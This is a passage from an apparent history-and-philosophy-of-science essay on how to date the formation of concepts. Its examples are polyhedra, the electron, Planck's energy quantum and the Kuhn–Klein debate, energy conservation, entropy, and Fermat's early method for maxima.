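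The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published counterexamples to Euler's formula in 1812–13. He had noticed crystals with other crystals inside them in a friend's mineral collection, which led him to consider a cube with a cube-shaped cavity. This solid has the corners, edges and faces of two cubes, so V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. It fits Legendre's definition because flat faces bound it inside and out. Cauchy's proof fails at the first step because removing a face from one cube leaves the other closed, so the surface can't be stretched flat. Lhuilier also described a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which V − E + F = 0.

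Mathematicians disagreed about whether such solids revealed a flaw in the definition. In 1865 August Ferdinand Möbius wrote a narrower definition, under which exactly two faces must meet at every edge and one can travel from any face to any other without passing through a corner. He wanted to exclude pairs of tetrahedra joined only along an edge or at a point, for which the total is 3. In 1890 Ernest de Jonquières rejected the hollow cube, arguing that it was really two polyhedra because a point could not move over its whole surface. He then rejected the picture frame on different grounds.

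Others accepted the strange solids and looked for a more general theorem. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, explain why the picture frame behaves differently. If it were made of rubber, one could inflate it into a ring but never into a ball. The total of 0 therefore reflects its shape.

The definition date therefore depends on which specialists judge the definition and when we ask them. A geometer in 1800 had no reason to look beyond Legendre's definition. Someone who agreed with Möbius would have moved the date 71 years later, to 1865, and Jonquières would have wanted further conditions. Lakatos remarks that defining a polyhedron as a surface suits topologists, who study what stretching leaves unchanged and are interested in polyhedra mainly as an aid to studying surfaces. A geometer interested in solids may just as reasonably want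 a different definition.

Precision alone doesn't make a definition adequate. Richard Baltzer suggested in 1860 that solids for which Euler's formula fails were not genuine polyhedra. If we define a polyhedron as a solid for which the formula holds, we can settle every case by counting, and Euler's theorem can never fail, but we learn nothing about solids from it. A definition has to let people state and prove things they didn't already put into it, and it can take decades to find out whether it does. A historian can at best say whose judgement the date given for a definition rests on and when they made it.

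### Acceptance

Textbooks provide evidence that a definition has been accepted. Someone who proposes a new definition usually has to argue for it. Once specialists regard it as standard, textbooks print it without an argument, and anyone who prefers another has to explain why. Lakatos found that some modern textbooks, including one by David Hilbert and Stephan Cohn-Vossen, give the conditions in Möbius's definition but not the joined tetrahedra that led him to write them. Lakatos disliked this practice because students couldn't see what the conditions were for, but the missing argument is evidence that the definition had become standard.

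A single textbook gives only a latest date for a definition's acceptance, since specialists may have accepted it long before the book appeared. If a historian can also find the last major textbook to use a rival definition, acceptance probably falls between the two publication dates, so the date is still censored but has a bound on each side.

Specialists can accept a concept well before they have a good definition of it. Around 1930 Paul Dirac was using a "function" that is zero everywhere except at a single point but has an area of one underneath it. No ordinary function has both properties, but physicists used it with good results, and Laurent Schwartz worked out a rigorous theory for it only in the 1940s. Lakatos contrasted Dirac, who lived to see his idea made rigorous, with Newton, whose calculus took centuries to formalise. The acceptance date should therefore be when specialists accepted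 the definition, not when they accepted the concept. Otherwise it could fall before the definition date, and a concept could count as finished while its users still couldn't say exactly what it was.

Acceptance can also come long after a good definition, as Miller's 1899 complaint about the group axioms shows. The delay may have little to do with how hard the concept is. Lhuilier had published his counterexamples by 1813, but the mineralogist Johann Hessel had to rediscover the hollow cube in 1832, and Louis Poinsot still didn't know about the picture frame in 1858. In 1890 Jonquières wrote of Cauchy's proof, "In 1811 all indecision should have disappeared." These men could have settled much of their disagreement by reading one another. An acceptance date partly measures how quickly specialists heard about a result, and that speed has changed a great deal since 1813.

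A historian can't wait for everyone to agree before calling a concept finished. Shapiro (2025) notes in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* that the logicians Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley rejected part of the standard definition of computability as late as 2013. Specialists still generally use the definition, so it seems reasonable to call it accepted.

### Enough for the purpose

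Kuhn left open how correct a discoverer's conception has to be. Schindler, in *Scientific Discovery* (2015), raised the electron as a difficulty. Physicists usually credit J. J. Thomson with discovering it in 1897, but he had no idea that electrons also behave like waves, which physicists learned only around 1927. If a discoverer's conception has to be wholly correct, Thomson didn't discover the electron. Possibly nobody has, because physicists may still not know all of its essential properties.

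Thomson also wrongly believed that his "corpuscles" had fixed positions inside atoms and were the only things atoms contained. But he had bent cathode rays, the beams produced in a nearly empty glass tube, with an electric field, which Heinrich Hertz and others had failed to do. This was good evidence that the rays carried negative charge. Their ratio of mass to charge was roughly a thousandth of a hydrogen ion's, and it was the same whatever gas was in the tube, so the charge couldn't belong to the gas molecules. He concluded that the rays consisted of particles smaller than atoms.

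Schindler's solution is to require only that the discoverer observe the thing or its direct effects, and correctly identify enough of its essential properties to distinguish it from everything else known at the time. In 1897 physicists knew of no other negatively charged particle smaller than an atom, so Thomson had identified enough to distinguish the electron. After the discovery of the muon in 1936, finding only that a particle was negatively charged was no longer enough to identify it as an electron.

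Schindler's criterion gives a stable date for the electron. We judge Thomson by what physicists needed to distinguish in 1897, so later discoveries about electrons don't make the date later. For the Higgs boson, the criterion gives March 2013 rather than July 2012, when physicists first announced the particle. The particle they announced also fitted rival theories, and they needed its spin and another property called parity to identify it as the one in the standard theory.

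But physicists had formed the concept decades before the discovery ended in March 2013. To date a concept, we need only the half of Schindler's criterion that concerns understanding.

When observation comes first, Schindler agrees with Kuhn that the discovery as a whole has no exact moment. His example is a pattern of magnetic stripes on the floor of the eastern Pacific. Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff detected it by 1958, but they tried to explain only the stripes where the magnetism was stronger than expected and ignored the weaker ones between them. In 1963 Frederick Vine, Drummond Matthews and Lawrence Morley explained both kinds. Molten rock rises at ocean ridges and records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses from time to time. The detection and the explanation can each be dated well enough to measure the five years between them.

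The philosopher Robert Hudson proposed a weaker test, which also gives definite dates. A discoverer needs only a description good enough to recognise the thing fairly reliably, even if parts of the description are false. Schindler objects that someone could recognise a beam of electrons by the green glow it produces on glass. By that standard, Julius Plücker might have discovered the electron in 1858, or Michael Faraday in 1838. Hudson could reply that the glow identifies only the beam, not the particles in it. But this reply seems to require some account of what electrons are, which is what Schindler asked for. The electron's discovery could therefore date from 1838, 1858, 1897, 1927 or some future year, depending on how much understanding we require.

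Schindler's solution has problems too. It relies on present physics to determine which properties are essential, so a major change in physics could still move the date. He also restricts his account mainly to the kinds of things found in nature and leaves out mathematics, where nobody observes a group as Thomson observed the effects of electrons.

Mathematicians could still use a version of his test by asking whether a definition was good enough for what its users were doing. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, similarly distinguish clear expressions from precise ones. An expression is clear if people can tell how it applies in the situations where they use it, and precise only if its meaning settles how it applies in every possible situation. They think that very few expressions are precise in this sense, and that people can usually do without such precision.

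The group concept has a different end date under this test. If the purpose was to solve Lagrange's problem about equations, Galois's one-property definition of 1832 was good enough. The concept then took 62 years from Lagrange's study, rather than the 112 years it took to reach Weber's definition. Someone who wanted to use groups in other branches of mathematics would have had to wait longer than 62 years.

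### Concepts that stay open

On another view, concepts are never finished, because no definition can cover every case that might arise. In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture". Suppose that chemists define gold by the light it gives off when heated, and then someone finds a substance that passes every test for gold but also emits a new kind of radiation. The chemists couldn't decide from their definition whether to call it gold. They could add a rule for this case, but not for all the cases that nobody has imagined.

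Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. We can remove the vagueness of "tall" by agreeing, as Shapiro and Roberts suggest, to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. With open texture, we don't know where the next doubtful case will come from, so we can't prepare a rule for it. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) describes the reasoning in two steps. We can't completely verify a statement because we haven't completely defined its terms, and we can't completely define them because no description of an object is ever complete.

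One objection is that a definition may cover a future case even if we don't know that it does. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke gave another reason to doubt the gold example. On their view, people use "gold" for whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples they already call gold. Chemists now define gold by the number of protons in its atoms, and can use this definition to decide whether Waismann's strange substance is gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the underlying metaphysics, but point out that this approach works only in a world similar enough to ours to have the same natural kinds.

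Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were closed. If you give the three sides of a triangle, he wrote, nothing remains to add to the description. Shapiro disagrees, and the polyhedron is one of his main examples. He argues that before the counterexamples appeared, nothing mathematicians had said or done settled whether a picture frame was a polyhedron. But he adds that mathematicians later sharpened the concept until no open texture seemed to remain. In *Open Texture and Mathematics*, Shapiro and Roberts (2021) connect this resistance to open texture with the importance of proof and rigour. Mathematical concepts may therefore start out open and become closed. If so, "never" is the wrong answer for at least some of them.

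If a merely possible case is enough to keep a concept unfinished, then gold, cats and electrons are all unfinished, and every duration is censored because it has no end date. This is a poor standard for measuring durations, because it doesn't distinguish a concept that specialists have used without difficulty for a century from one they still can't state. Waismann gives a good reason not to call any definition final, but a definition can be open to revision long after people have finished forming the concept.

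### Corrections and extensions

Whether a later change should move the end date depends on what it shows about the earlier definition. The change is a correction if the definition misclassified cases it was supposed to cover, and an extension if the definition still works for those cases but specialists now apply the concept to new ones. Weber's additional rule for infinite groups was an extension, since his 1882 definition still works for finite ones. The wave behaviour of electrons showed that Thomson's picture of them was incomplete, but not that he had picked out the wrong thing. His ratio of mass to charge still distinguishes an electron from a muon, which is about two hundred times heavier.

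Before 1905, physicists assumed that two events either happened at the same time or did not, whoever was observing them. Albert Einstein showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Earlier physicists had therefore been wrong about simultaneity, rather than leaving the question undecided.

| Later change | Did the earlier definition or conception fail within its own scope? | Type of change |
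|---|---|---|
| Weber's rule for infinite groups, 1890s | No | Extension |
| Wave behaviour of electrons, about 1927 | No, if Thomson needed only to distinguish electrons | Extension |
| Einstein on simultaneity, 1905 | Yes | Correction |
| Chemists give up oxygen as the principle of acidity, after 1810 | Only if acidity was part of the definition | Disputed |
| Jonquières rejects the hollow cube, 1890 | Only if he was right that it isn't a polyhedron | Disputed |

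If extensions moved the end date, successful concepts would appear to have taken longer to form than abandoned ones, simply because mathematicians and scientists kept finding new uses for them. It makes more sense to treat an extension as a new episode with its own start and end. The revision date, which includes both kinds of change, can still record it.

The distinction is not always this clear. Later in the dialogue, Lakatos's pupil Pi argues that the picture frame became a counterexample only because mathematicians had stretched the word "polyhedron" to include it. Under the unstated rules of the older language, it wasn't a polyhedron, so it didn't refute the old theorem. Waismann had a related doubt. He thought that asking whether a word has kept its meaning through such a change relies on "too blurred an expression", because nobody has a sharp test for sameness of meaning.

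Pi's argument is strongest when the older concept had no written definition. Legendre had written a definition, and it included the hollow cube before Lhuilier described one. Later specialists who looked for a more general theorem still included the hollow cube, but Jonquières excluded it. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether Legendre's definition needed correction.

Shapiro's discussion of size adds another difficult case. People long accepted that a whole is larger than any of its parts, and also that two collections are the same size if their members pair off exactly. These principles agree for finite collections, but they conflict for infinite ones. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet the two collections pair off exactly, 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on. Mathematicians therefore had to correct the older concept, but the conflict didn't determine which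 principle to keep. Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle, and Shapiro reports that Paolo Mancosu has shown how to build a consistent, though less elegant, theory on the other.

Anyone who uses the distinction also has to guard against hindsight, because almost any failed definition looks correct if we narrow its scope afterwards. Physicists before 1905, for instance, did not limit their idea of simultaneity to slow-moving observers. We would have to add that limit in hindsight to say that Einstein merely extended the idea. The fair test is the scope people claimed for a definition before the trouble arose. Without that test, historians would tend to reclassify corrections as extensions and make concepts look finished too early.

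Under that rule, corrections should move the end date, but an extension should move it only if the concept needs that extension to solve the problem that marks the start date. Someone who starts with Lagrange's work on equations doesn't need to wait for infinite groups, because rearranging the roots of an equation only produces finite ones. But a mathematician studying the symmetry of a circle would need infinite groups from the start, because a circle can turn through any angle.

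## Physics: the energy quantum, energy conservation and entropy

On 14 December 1900 Max Planck gave a lecture in Berlin in which he divided energy into equal portions of size hν, where ν is a frequency and h is a constant he had introduced. The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld later called that day the birthday of quantum theory. Historians agree on when Planck wrote the formula down, but since 1978 they have disagreed about whether he thought energy really comes in such portions or divided it only to have something to count. Galois plainly knew what he was using when he used groups before defining them, but Planck may have written down the quantum without having the idea. In that case, the concept began later, with someone who read him.

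### Radiation in a closed box

In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff studied the heat and light inside a closed cavity whose walls stay at a fixed temperature. He showed that this radiation, which physicists call black-body radiation, settles into a mixture of frequencies that depends only on the temperature, whatever the walls are made of. A single function therefore had to give the energy at each frequency and temperature, but Kirchhoff didn't know what it was. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula that fitted all the measurements then available, although his derivation was weak.

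Planck came to the problem in the mid-1890s because of his interest in entropy. This is a quantity that physicists calculate from heat and temperature, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of an isolated system never falls. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann thought that a fall was merely very improbable, but Planck believed that the law had no exceptions. He hoped to show that electromagnetism alone drives radiation towards equilibrium. He imagined a cavity containing "resonators", tiny electrical oscillators that each absorb and emit radiation around one frequency. He didn't think that real walls contained such things. Kirchhoff's result allowed him to choose any material, and resonators were the easiest to calculate with. From James Clerk Maxwell's equations he derived

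u = (8πν²/c³) U

where u is the energy of the radiation at frequency ν (per unit of volume and of frequency), U is the average energy of a resonator with that frequency, and c is the speed of light. After that he needed only to find how U depends on temperature.

In 1899 Planck thought he had derived Wien's formula from the second law. Within months, measurements at long wavelengths disagreed with it. In October 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum told him that for very long waves the energy was proportional to the temperature. Martin Klein reconstructs Planck's next steps in *Max Planck and Beginnings of the Quantum Theory* (1962). Planck had been working with the second derivative of a resonator's entropy S with respect to its energy U. The negative reciprocal of this derivative is proportional to U if Wien's formula holds, and to U² if energy is proportional to temperature. Planck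 took U(γ + U), where γ depends only on frequency, as the simplest expression approximately proportional to U at low energies and to U² at high ones. Integrating the resulting equation gave him a new radiation formula. Rubens compared it with his measurements that night, and called on Planck the next morning to say that it fitted at every point.

Helge Kragh, in *Max Planck*, describes the standard textbook version, in which quantum theory emerged because classical physics had given a wildly wrong prediction for black-body radiation. Klein found no sign that anyone in 1900 was aware of such a crisis. Lord Rayleigh had published the classical prediction that June, in a two-page note. Klein thinks that Planck probably knew of the note, because Rubens and Kurlbaum compared Rayleigh's formula with four others, but that he saw it as one more attempt to fit the data. Klein's account removes the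 motive that textbooks give Planck for breaking with classical physics, which bears on what he meant in December.

### Counting energy elements

Planck now had a formula that worked but no theory to explain it. In *On the theory of the Energy Distribution Law of the Normal Spectrum*, his lecture of December 1900, he reminded his audience that he valued the formula less for its fit to the data than for its simple structure and the simple logarithmic expression it gave for entropy. To explain that expression, he turned to a method Boltzmann had published in 1877, which related the entropy of a gas, S, to the number of ways, W, in which its molecules can share the energy. In Planck's notation, S = k ln W, where k is a constant.

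Suppose that N resonators of the same frequency share a total energy E. If energy is infinitely divisible, they can share it in infinitely many ways, and there is nothing to count. Planck therefore treated E as P equal elements of size ε, so that E = Pε. The number of ways to share them is

W = (N + P − 1)! / (P! (N − 1)!)

Paul Ehrenfest later gave the proof that textbooks now use. It represents the P elements as dots in a row, with N − 1 bars among them to separate one resonator's share from the next. Each arrangement of dots and bars is one way of sharing the energy, and the formula gives the number of arrangements.

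For large N and P, taking k ln W and dividing by N gives the entropy of one resonator:

S = k [(1 + U/ε) ln(1 + U/ε) − (U/ε) ln(U/ε)]

Wien had shown earlier that S can depend on energy and frequency only through the ratio U/ν. The element ε must therefore be proportional to the frequency, and Planck wrote ε = hν. Since 1/T is the derivative of S with respect to U, where T is the absolute temperature, it follows that

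U = hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Multiplying by 8πν²/c³ gives the formula that Planck had guessed in October.

Planck also used the radiation measurements to calculate h and k. From k he obtained the number of molecules in a mole of gas and the charge of the electron, both within 3 per cent of the modern values. Klein calls Planck's estimates by far the best that anyone had published. Planck emphasized these results much more than any claim about discrete energy.

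We can see why in a small case with two resonators, A and B, and three energy elements, where W = 4!/(3! × 1!) = 4. The table lists the four arrangements and two ways of understanding each.

| Elements held by A and B | If energy is discrete | If energy is continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | A has exactly 3ε, B has 0 | A has between 3ε and 4ε, B between 0 and ε |
| 2 and 1 | A has exactly 2ε, B has ε | A has between 2ε and 3ε, B between ε and 2ε |
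| 1 and 2 | A has exactly ε, B has 2ε | A has between ε and 2ε, B between 2ε and 3ε |
| 0 and 3 | A has 0, B has exactly 3ε | A has between 0 and ε, B between 3ε and 4ε |

The count is 4 and the entropy is k ln 4 in either case. A resonator can have an energy of 2.5ε in the last column but not in the middle one, and we can't tell from the counting which column Planck had in mind. However, the last column doesn't fix the total energy, which could be anything from 3ε to nearly 5ε. Boltzmann had used both descriptions in 1877, starting with discrete energies, which he called a fiction, and then switching to ranges.

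At the end of his calculation Boltzmann let ε shrink to zero, but Planck could not do the same. If ε is much smaller than U, the entropy is approximately k(1 + ln U − ln ε), so ε only adds a constant. Then 1/T = k/U, so U = kT at every frequency and u = 8πν²kT/c³. This is the Rayleigh–Jeans law, the classical prediction of the textbook story. It works for long waves, but it gives more and more energy at higher frequencies, so the cavity would contain an infinite amount. Planck needed elements of a fixed, finite size to get the right answer. That was new, but dividing energy into ranges of fixed size does not rule out the energies in between.

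### What Planck meant

The main disagreement, between Klein and Thomas Kuhn (*Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity*, 1978), is only about the energy of the resonators. Peter Galison's *Kuhn and the Quantum Controversy* (1981) points out that both accept that Planck was adapting Boltzmann's method, that he singled out the new constant as important, and that he never treated light itself as a collection of particles.

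Olivier Darrigol sorted the historians into three groups in an essay for *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000).

| Group | Who is in it | View of Planck in 1900 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Klein, Friedrich Hund, Res Jost and most textbooks; Léon Rosenfeld and Max Jammer with reservations | Resonators can have only whole multiples of hν | The wording and logic of the December proof, tradition and, for Klein, early readers |
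| Indeterminacy | Hans Kangro, Allan Needell, Galison | Planck had no settled view | What Planck said he was trying to do |
| Continuity | Kuhn, Darrigol | Resonator energy varies continuously | Planck's aims, and the details of his calculations from 1894 onwards |

Klein argued that Planck's calculation needs quanta, because his formula comes out only if ε stays finite, and in statistical mechanics as physicists now understand it, a finite ε means discrete energies. Klein thought Planck didn't notice this because he knew little about the equipartition theorem, the classical result that gives every resonator an average energy of kT. In Klein's view, Planck therefore introduced quanta without recognising how radical they were. Reviewing Kuhn's book in 1979, Klein added that others had seen the quanta in Planck's papers. Hendrik Lorentz had written in 1903 of "a certain number of finite portions"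 of energy, and Ehrenfest and James Jeans drew attention to the same feature in 1905.

This resembles the case for crediting Kronecker with groups, but Kronecker's rules fit only finite groups, whereas the count in Planck's lecture works equally well for continuous energies. To find discreteness in Planck's paper, a reader has to add a theory that Planck didn't yet accept. The early readers show what physicists could find in Planck's theory a few years later, which is good evidence of its influence but weak evidence of Planck's own thinking.

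Kuhn gave three arguments that Planck treated resonator energy as continuous. First, Planck needed Maxwell's equations to connect resonators with radiation, and in Maxwell's theory a resonator gains and loses energy continuously, so restricting its energy to discrete values would have undermined his derivation. Second, he was following Boltzmann, who treated discrete energies and ranges of energy as interchangeable, so he could have used the discrete version as a shortcut. Third, in his *Lectures* of 1906, Planck wrote of resonators with a given energy, then added that it would be better to say an energy within a given region. The theory in the *Lectures* is otherwise much the same as in 1900 and 1901. Kuhn concluded that until after 1906 "the concept of restricted resonator energy played no role" in Planck's thought.

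Klein agreed that Planck avoided discrete energies in 1906 but called this a retreat from his 1900 position. Kuhn's reading is simpler, because it doesn't require Planck to have adopted a radical idea, said almost nothing about it and then dropped it. But the 1906 wording is weaker evidence for Kuhn's reading than it looks, because Planck could evidently still use the language of ranges after he had accepted quanta. In 1908 he told Lorentz in a letter that a resonator's energy is a whole number times hν, and in lectures in New York the following year he again wrote about the probability that a resonator's energy lies between two values.

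Darrigol sides with Kuhn but found a more serious problem with his argument. If Planck had followed Boltzmann faithfully, he should have let ε go to zero and arrived at the Rayleigh–Jeans law. Kuhn's argument therefore requires that Planck carelessly misapplied Boltzmann's method while taking care not to contradict Maxwell.

In his 1980 dissertation, Needell argued that Planck adopted Boltzmann's equation in 1900 without adopting his view of entropy. Planck still thought that the second law had no exceptions, and he accepted the statistical view only around 1914. He took the W in that equation to measure the disorder in a resonator's rapid, unobservable motions. He had deliberately left the inner workings of resonators unspecified, so he could use Maxwell's equations for their average behaviour and leave open what the energy elements meant on a finer scale.

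Darrigol reached a similar conclusion independently, from the mathematics. Boltzmann would have treated the four arrangements in the small case as two states of a gas, one with energies 3ε and 0 and the other with energies 2ε and ε, with two arrangements in each. He would then have looked for the state with the most arrangements, and for his results to describe a real gas, ε had to be small enough for the energies to look continuous. Planck cared only about the total energy of his resonators, so he grouped all four arrangements together. How the energy was spread among the resonators had no observable meaning for him, and he had no reason to make ε small. This is a better explanation of why ε stayed in Planck's formula than a hidden belief in quanta or a misreading of Boltzmann.

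Darrigol also relied on a remark that other historians had almost never quoted. Planck told his audience that if dividing E by ε didn't give a whole number, they could take a whole number close to it. If every resonator held a whole number of elements, the total would also be a whole number, and there would be nothing to round off. Darrigol thought that this, with a reference Planck made in 1901 to a philosopher's work on continuous probabilities, removed the last trace of doubt. The remark does fit the continuous reading better, but Darrigol's conclusion seems too strong. Someone who believed in discrete energies could give the same advice about an energy known only from measurement, and the remark does not appear in Planck's fuller paper, *On the Law of Distribution of Energy in the Normal Spectrum* (1901).

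Needell himself stayed in the middle group. He wrote that the answer depends partly on "the level of commitment one requires to credit someone with such an introduction". A weak requirement is that an author write down an equation that turns out to need the concept, which Planck did in 1900. Stricter requirements are that he state the concept as an assumption or believe that nature works that way. Planck did neither in 1900, or at least left no clear evidence of it. Galison similarly thought that the question of discreteness was peripheral to Planck, who was trying to save a research programme of several years with techniques he hardly knew. In Galison's view, a scientist at such a time need not have a consistent view on everything. Darrigol replied that Planck's reasoning was coherent though incomplete, and that Planck had stated its basis openly in 1900 when he wrote that entropy depends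 on disorder.

Planck's own recollections support the middle or the continuous reading. In his Nobel lecture of 1920 he said that, after his derivation, the new constant could still have been either a fiction or a real physical idea. He credited later researchers with settling the matter and Einstein with the first breakthrough. Near the end of his life he wrote that the constant meant a much more radical break than he had at first suspected. Lavoisier's later account of oxygen showed how unreliable such recollections can be, but Lavoisier was claiming credit for himself, while Planck was crediting others. According to Klein, Planck also confirmed in 1943 Rosenfeld's suspicion that Planck had started from the entropy his October formula required and worked backwards until he recognised the expression for W. Someone who finds an equation in this way can easily have it before he knows what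 it means.

### Einstein and Ehrenfest, 1905–1906

Rayleigh returned to the subject in 1905 and admitted that he had not managed to follow Planck's reasoning. He couldn't see why two arguments based on Boltzmann's ideas led to different formulas. Jeans answered that Planck had no right to keep ε finite and that the true value of h was zero. Jeans was wrong about h, but he had identified where Planck departed from classical physics.

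Albert Einstein found it too in 1905, and drew the opposite conclusion. He derived the classical law and pointed out that it gives an infinite amount of energy. He then showed that at high frequencies, where Wien's old formula still works, radiation behaves as though it consists of separate quanta of energy hν. He used this to explain the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. His claim about quanta went beyond Planck's papers because it concerned light itself. Galison notes that Einstein at first thought it contradicted Planck's theory.

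Einstein changed his mind within a year. In 1906 he argued that Planck's derivation makes sense only if a resonator's energy is always a whole multiple of hν and changes in jumps when it absorbs or emits radiation. Ehrenfest reached the same conclusion that year. He later explained that Boltzmann's statistics give equal weight to equal ranges of position and momentum, while Planck's formula requires all the weight to fall on certain energies.

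Kuhn dated the break to these papers, and in the 1987 edition of his book he defended this date and argued that the episode fitted his general account of scientific change. Jan Potters, in *Opening up HPS-debates*, quotes him as moving the start of the quantum revolution from the end of 1900 to 1906. Jochen Büttner, Jürgen Renn and Matthias Schemmel, in the same collection as Darrigol's essay, object that Kuhn's theory requires a crisis before a revolution, and that physicists recognised a crisis only gradually, above all at the 1911 Solvay conference. Potters answers that Kuhn had placed only the start of the revolution in 1906 and had never made a crisis strictly necessary. He also thinks Kuhn was close to the middle group, because Kuhn too held that Planck had left the physical meaning of h open. If Potters is right, Kuhn and Needell disagree mainly about how much weight to give Planck's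 preference for continuity.

The date could change again. Einstein's letters to Mileva Marić, which Kuhn didn't have when he wrote the book, show that Einstein was reading Planck closely by 1899 and doubting some of Planck's assumptions in 1901. Büttner and colleagues remark that these letters might tempt someone to date the quantum revolution back to about 1900, this time because of Einstein. But these were only doubts about Planck's account of resonators, and Einstein didn't state in print that the resonators' energy is discrete until 1906.

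The evidence suggests that Planck wrote the formula in 1900, but that Einstein and Ehrenfest took it to mean that energy is quantized only in 1906. That makes 1906 the better formulation date and Planck's lecture the work of a precursor. Planck is a much stronger case of a precursor than Maupertuis is for heredity, because Einstein and Ehrenfest were trying to understand Planck's equation. Clayton Gearhart (2002), in *Planck, the quantum, and the historians*, calls Planck's derivation the first step in the introduction of quantum concepts into physics, which is true on any of the three readings. Historians interested in credit may reasonably keep 1900. Darrigol points out that physicists credit J. J. Thomson with the electron, although the particle Emil Wiechert announced a few months earlier was more like the modern one.

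The problem date for the quantum is 1859, when Kirchhoff showed that there was a universal function to find. The precursor date is 1877, when Boltzmann used energy elements in a paper, though only as a fiction. 1906 can also serve as the definition date, because Einstein's statement of that year is precise and enough to derive the radiation law. But in 1925 Werner Heisenberg's quantum mechanics gave the energies of an oscillator as ½hν, 1½hν, 2½hν and so on. These still differ by hν, but they are not whole multiples of it. This makes 1925 the revision date, and also the definition date for anyone who requires the definition to give the right energies. For acceptance, Kuhn emphasised a lecture by Lorentz in 1908. The Solvay conference of 1911 seems a safer choice, because it was the first international meeting at which physicists widely agreed that Planck's formula required changes in the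 foundations of physics.

### Energy conservation and entropy

The meaning of energy conservation came before much of its mathematics. In 1842 the German physician Robert Mayer claimed that "force", his word for energy, changes its form but never its total amount, and he estimated how much mechanical work is equivalent to a given amount of heat. This gives a formulation date, although James Joule began publishing much better measurements in 1843. Hermann von Helmholtz put the principle into general mathematical form in 1847, which can serve as the definition date, but someone who wants a full treatment of heat might prefer 1850, when Rudolf Clausius introduced a function for the energy inside a body. In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), Kuhn listed twelve men who had worked out essential parts of the idea for themselves. He doubted that they had all discovered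 the same thing, because their papers look alike mainly to readers who know the later theory. He attributed the coincidence to interest in engines, German philosophers' search for unity in nature, and new ways of converting one kind of effect into another, many of which followed from Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800. That year can serve as the problem date, though a historian of engines would choose another. The precursor date is 1686, when Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued for measuring the force of a moving body by its mass times the square of its speed. He called this quantity *vis viva*, or living force, and held that its total stays the same. Acceptance had come by 1867, when William Thomson and Peter Guthrie Tait built a major textbook around energy. The revision date is 1905, when Einstein concluded that a body's mass is a measure of its energy, so physicists had to include mass in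 the total. One could also choose 1915, because in general relativity the total energy often has no clear definition.

The formula for entropy came eleven years before the word. The problem date is 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get from heat. This may also be the precursor date, because the British physicist Hugh Callendar argued in 1911 that Carnot's "caloric" was really entropy, although Carnot also used the word for heat. In 1854 Clausius showed that the amounts of heat entering or leaving a reversible engine, each divided by the absolute temperature, add up to zero over a complete cycle. In 1865 he used this result to define a quantity for every state of a body, which he named entropy. The formulation date is therefore 1854 and the definition date 1865, though a historian who wants the general quantity, rather than a rule about cycles, will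 put both in 1865. Acceptance probably came between 1875, when Maxwell corrected a wrong explanation of the term in his textbook on heat, and 1897, when Planck treated Clausius's meaning as standard in his own textbook. In 1877 Boltzmann made the second law a matter of probability, which corrected the law Clausius had stated without exceptions but left his definition of entropy usable. In 1902 Josiah Willard Gibbs defined entropy for a range of possible states, each with its own probability. His book can supply the revision date, although this was arguably an extension, and later specialists extended the concept further to quantum systems and to information.

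| Marker | Energy quantum | Energy conservation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem date | 1859, Kirchhoff | 1800, Volta (disputed) | 1824, Carnot |
| Precursor date | 1877, Boltzmann | 1686, Leibniz | 1824, Carnot (disputed) |
| Formulation date | 1906, Einstein and Ehrenfest, or 1900, Planck (disputed) | 1842, Mayer (disputed) | 1854, Clausius, or 1865 (disputed) |
| Definition date | 1906, Einstein, or 1925, Heisenberg (disputed) | 1847, Helmholtz, or 1850, Clausius (disputed) | 1865, Clausius |
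| Acceptance date | 1911, Solvay conference, or 1908, Lorentz (disputed) | By 1867 | Between 1875 and 1897 |
| Revision date | 1925, Heisenberg | 1905, Einstein, or 1915 (disputed) | 1902, Gibbs (disputed) |

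## Mathematics: the derivative and computability

Planck probably wrote down his equation before he had the idea that physicists now find in it. Eighteenth-century mathematicians, by contrast, knew what they were using when they used the derivative, and built much of physics on it, but they couldn't define it well. The derivative of a quantity is the rate at which it changes or, on a graph, the steepness of the curve at a point. Computability took far less time to define. Logicians needed a definition by 1928, and by 1936 they had several that turned out to be equivalent.

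Grabiner (1983), in *The Changing Concept of Change*, divides the history of the derivative into four stages. Mathematicians first used it, then discovered it, then explored and developed it, and only then defined it. Grabiner begins by recalling that when she asked her students to define a relative maximum, a point higher than its neighbours, they said it was where the derivative was zero. They defined a minimum the same way. This definition is wrong, because the curve y = x³ has a derivative of zero at x = 0 but neither a maximum nor a minimum there. Grabiner still came to think that the students understood calculus very well. They could find maxima, and they had forgotten that anyone ever had to do it without derivatives.

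### Fermat's method

Greek geometers thought of a tangent as a line that touches a curve without cutting it. They could find tangents to circles, conic sections and a few other curves. Around 1630 René Descartes and Pierre Fermat independently found how to represent curves by equations. Any equation now gave a curve, so mathematicians had far more curves than the Greek methods could handle. The Greek idea of a tangent didn't always fit these curves either. For instance, the tangent to y = x³ at x = 0 cuts through the curve.

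Fermat found his method for maxima at about the same time. His first example was to divide a line of length B into two parts whose product is as large as possible. If one part is A, the other is B − A, and the product is

A(B − A) = AB − A²

He then replaced A by A + E, which gives

(A + E)(B − A − E) = AB − A² + BE − 2AE − E²

Fermat treated the two products as though they were equal. Cancelling the terms they share leaves BE = 2AE + E², and dividing by E gives

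B = 2A + E

He then dropped E and got A = B/2, so the best place to cut the line is the middle.

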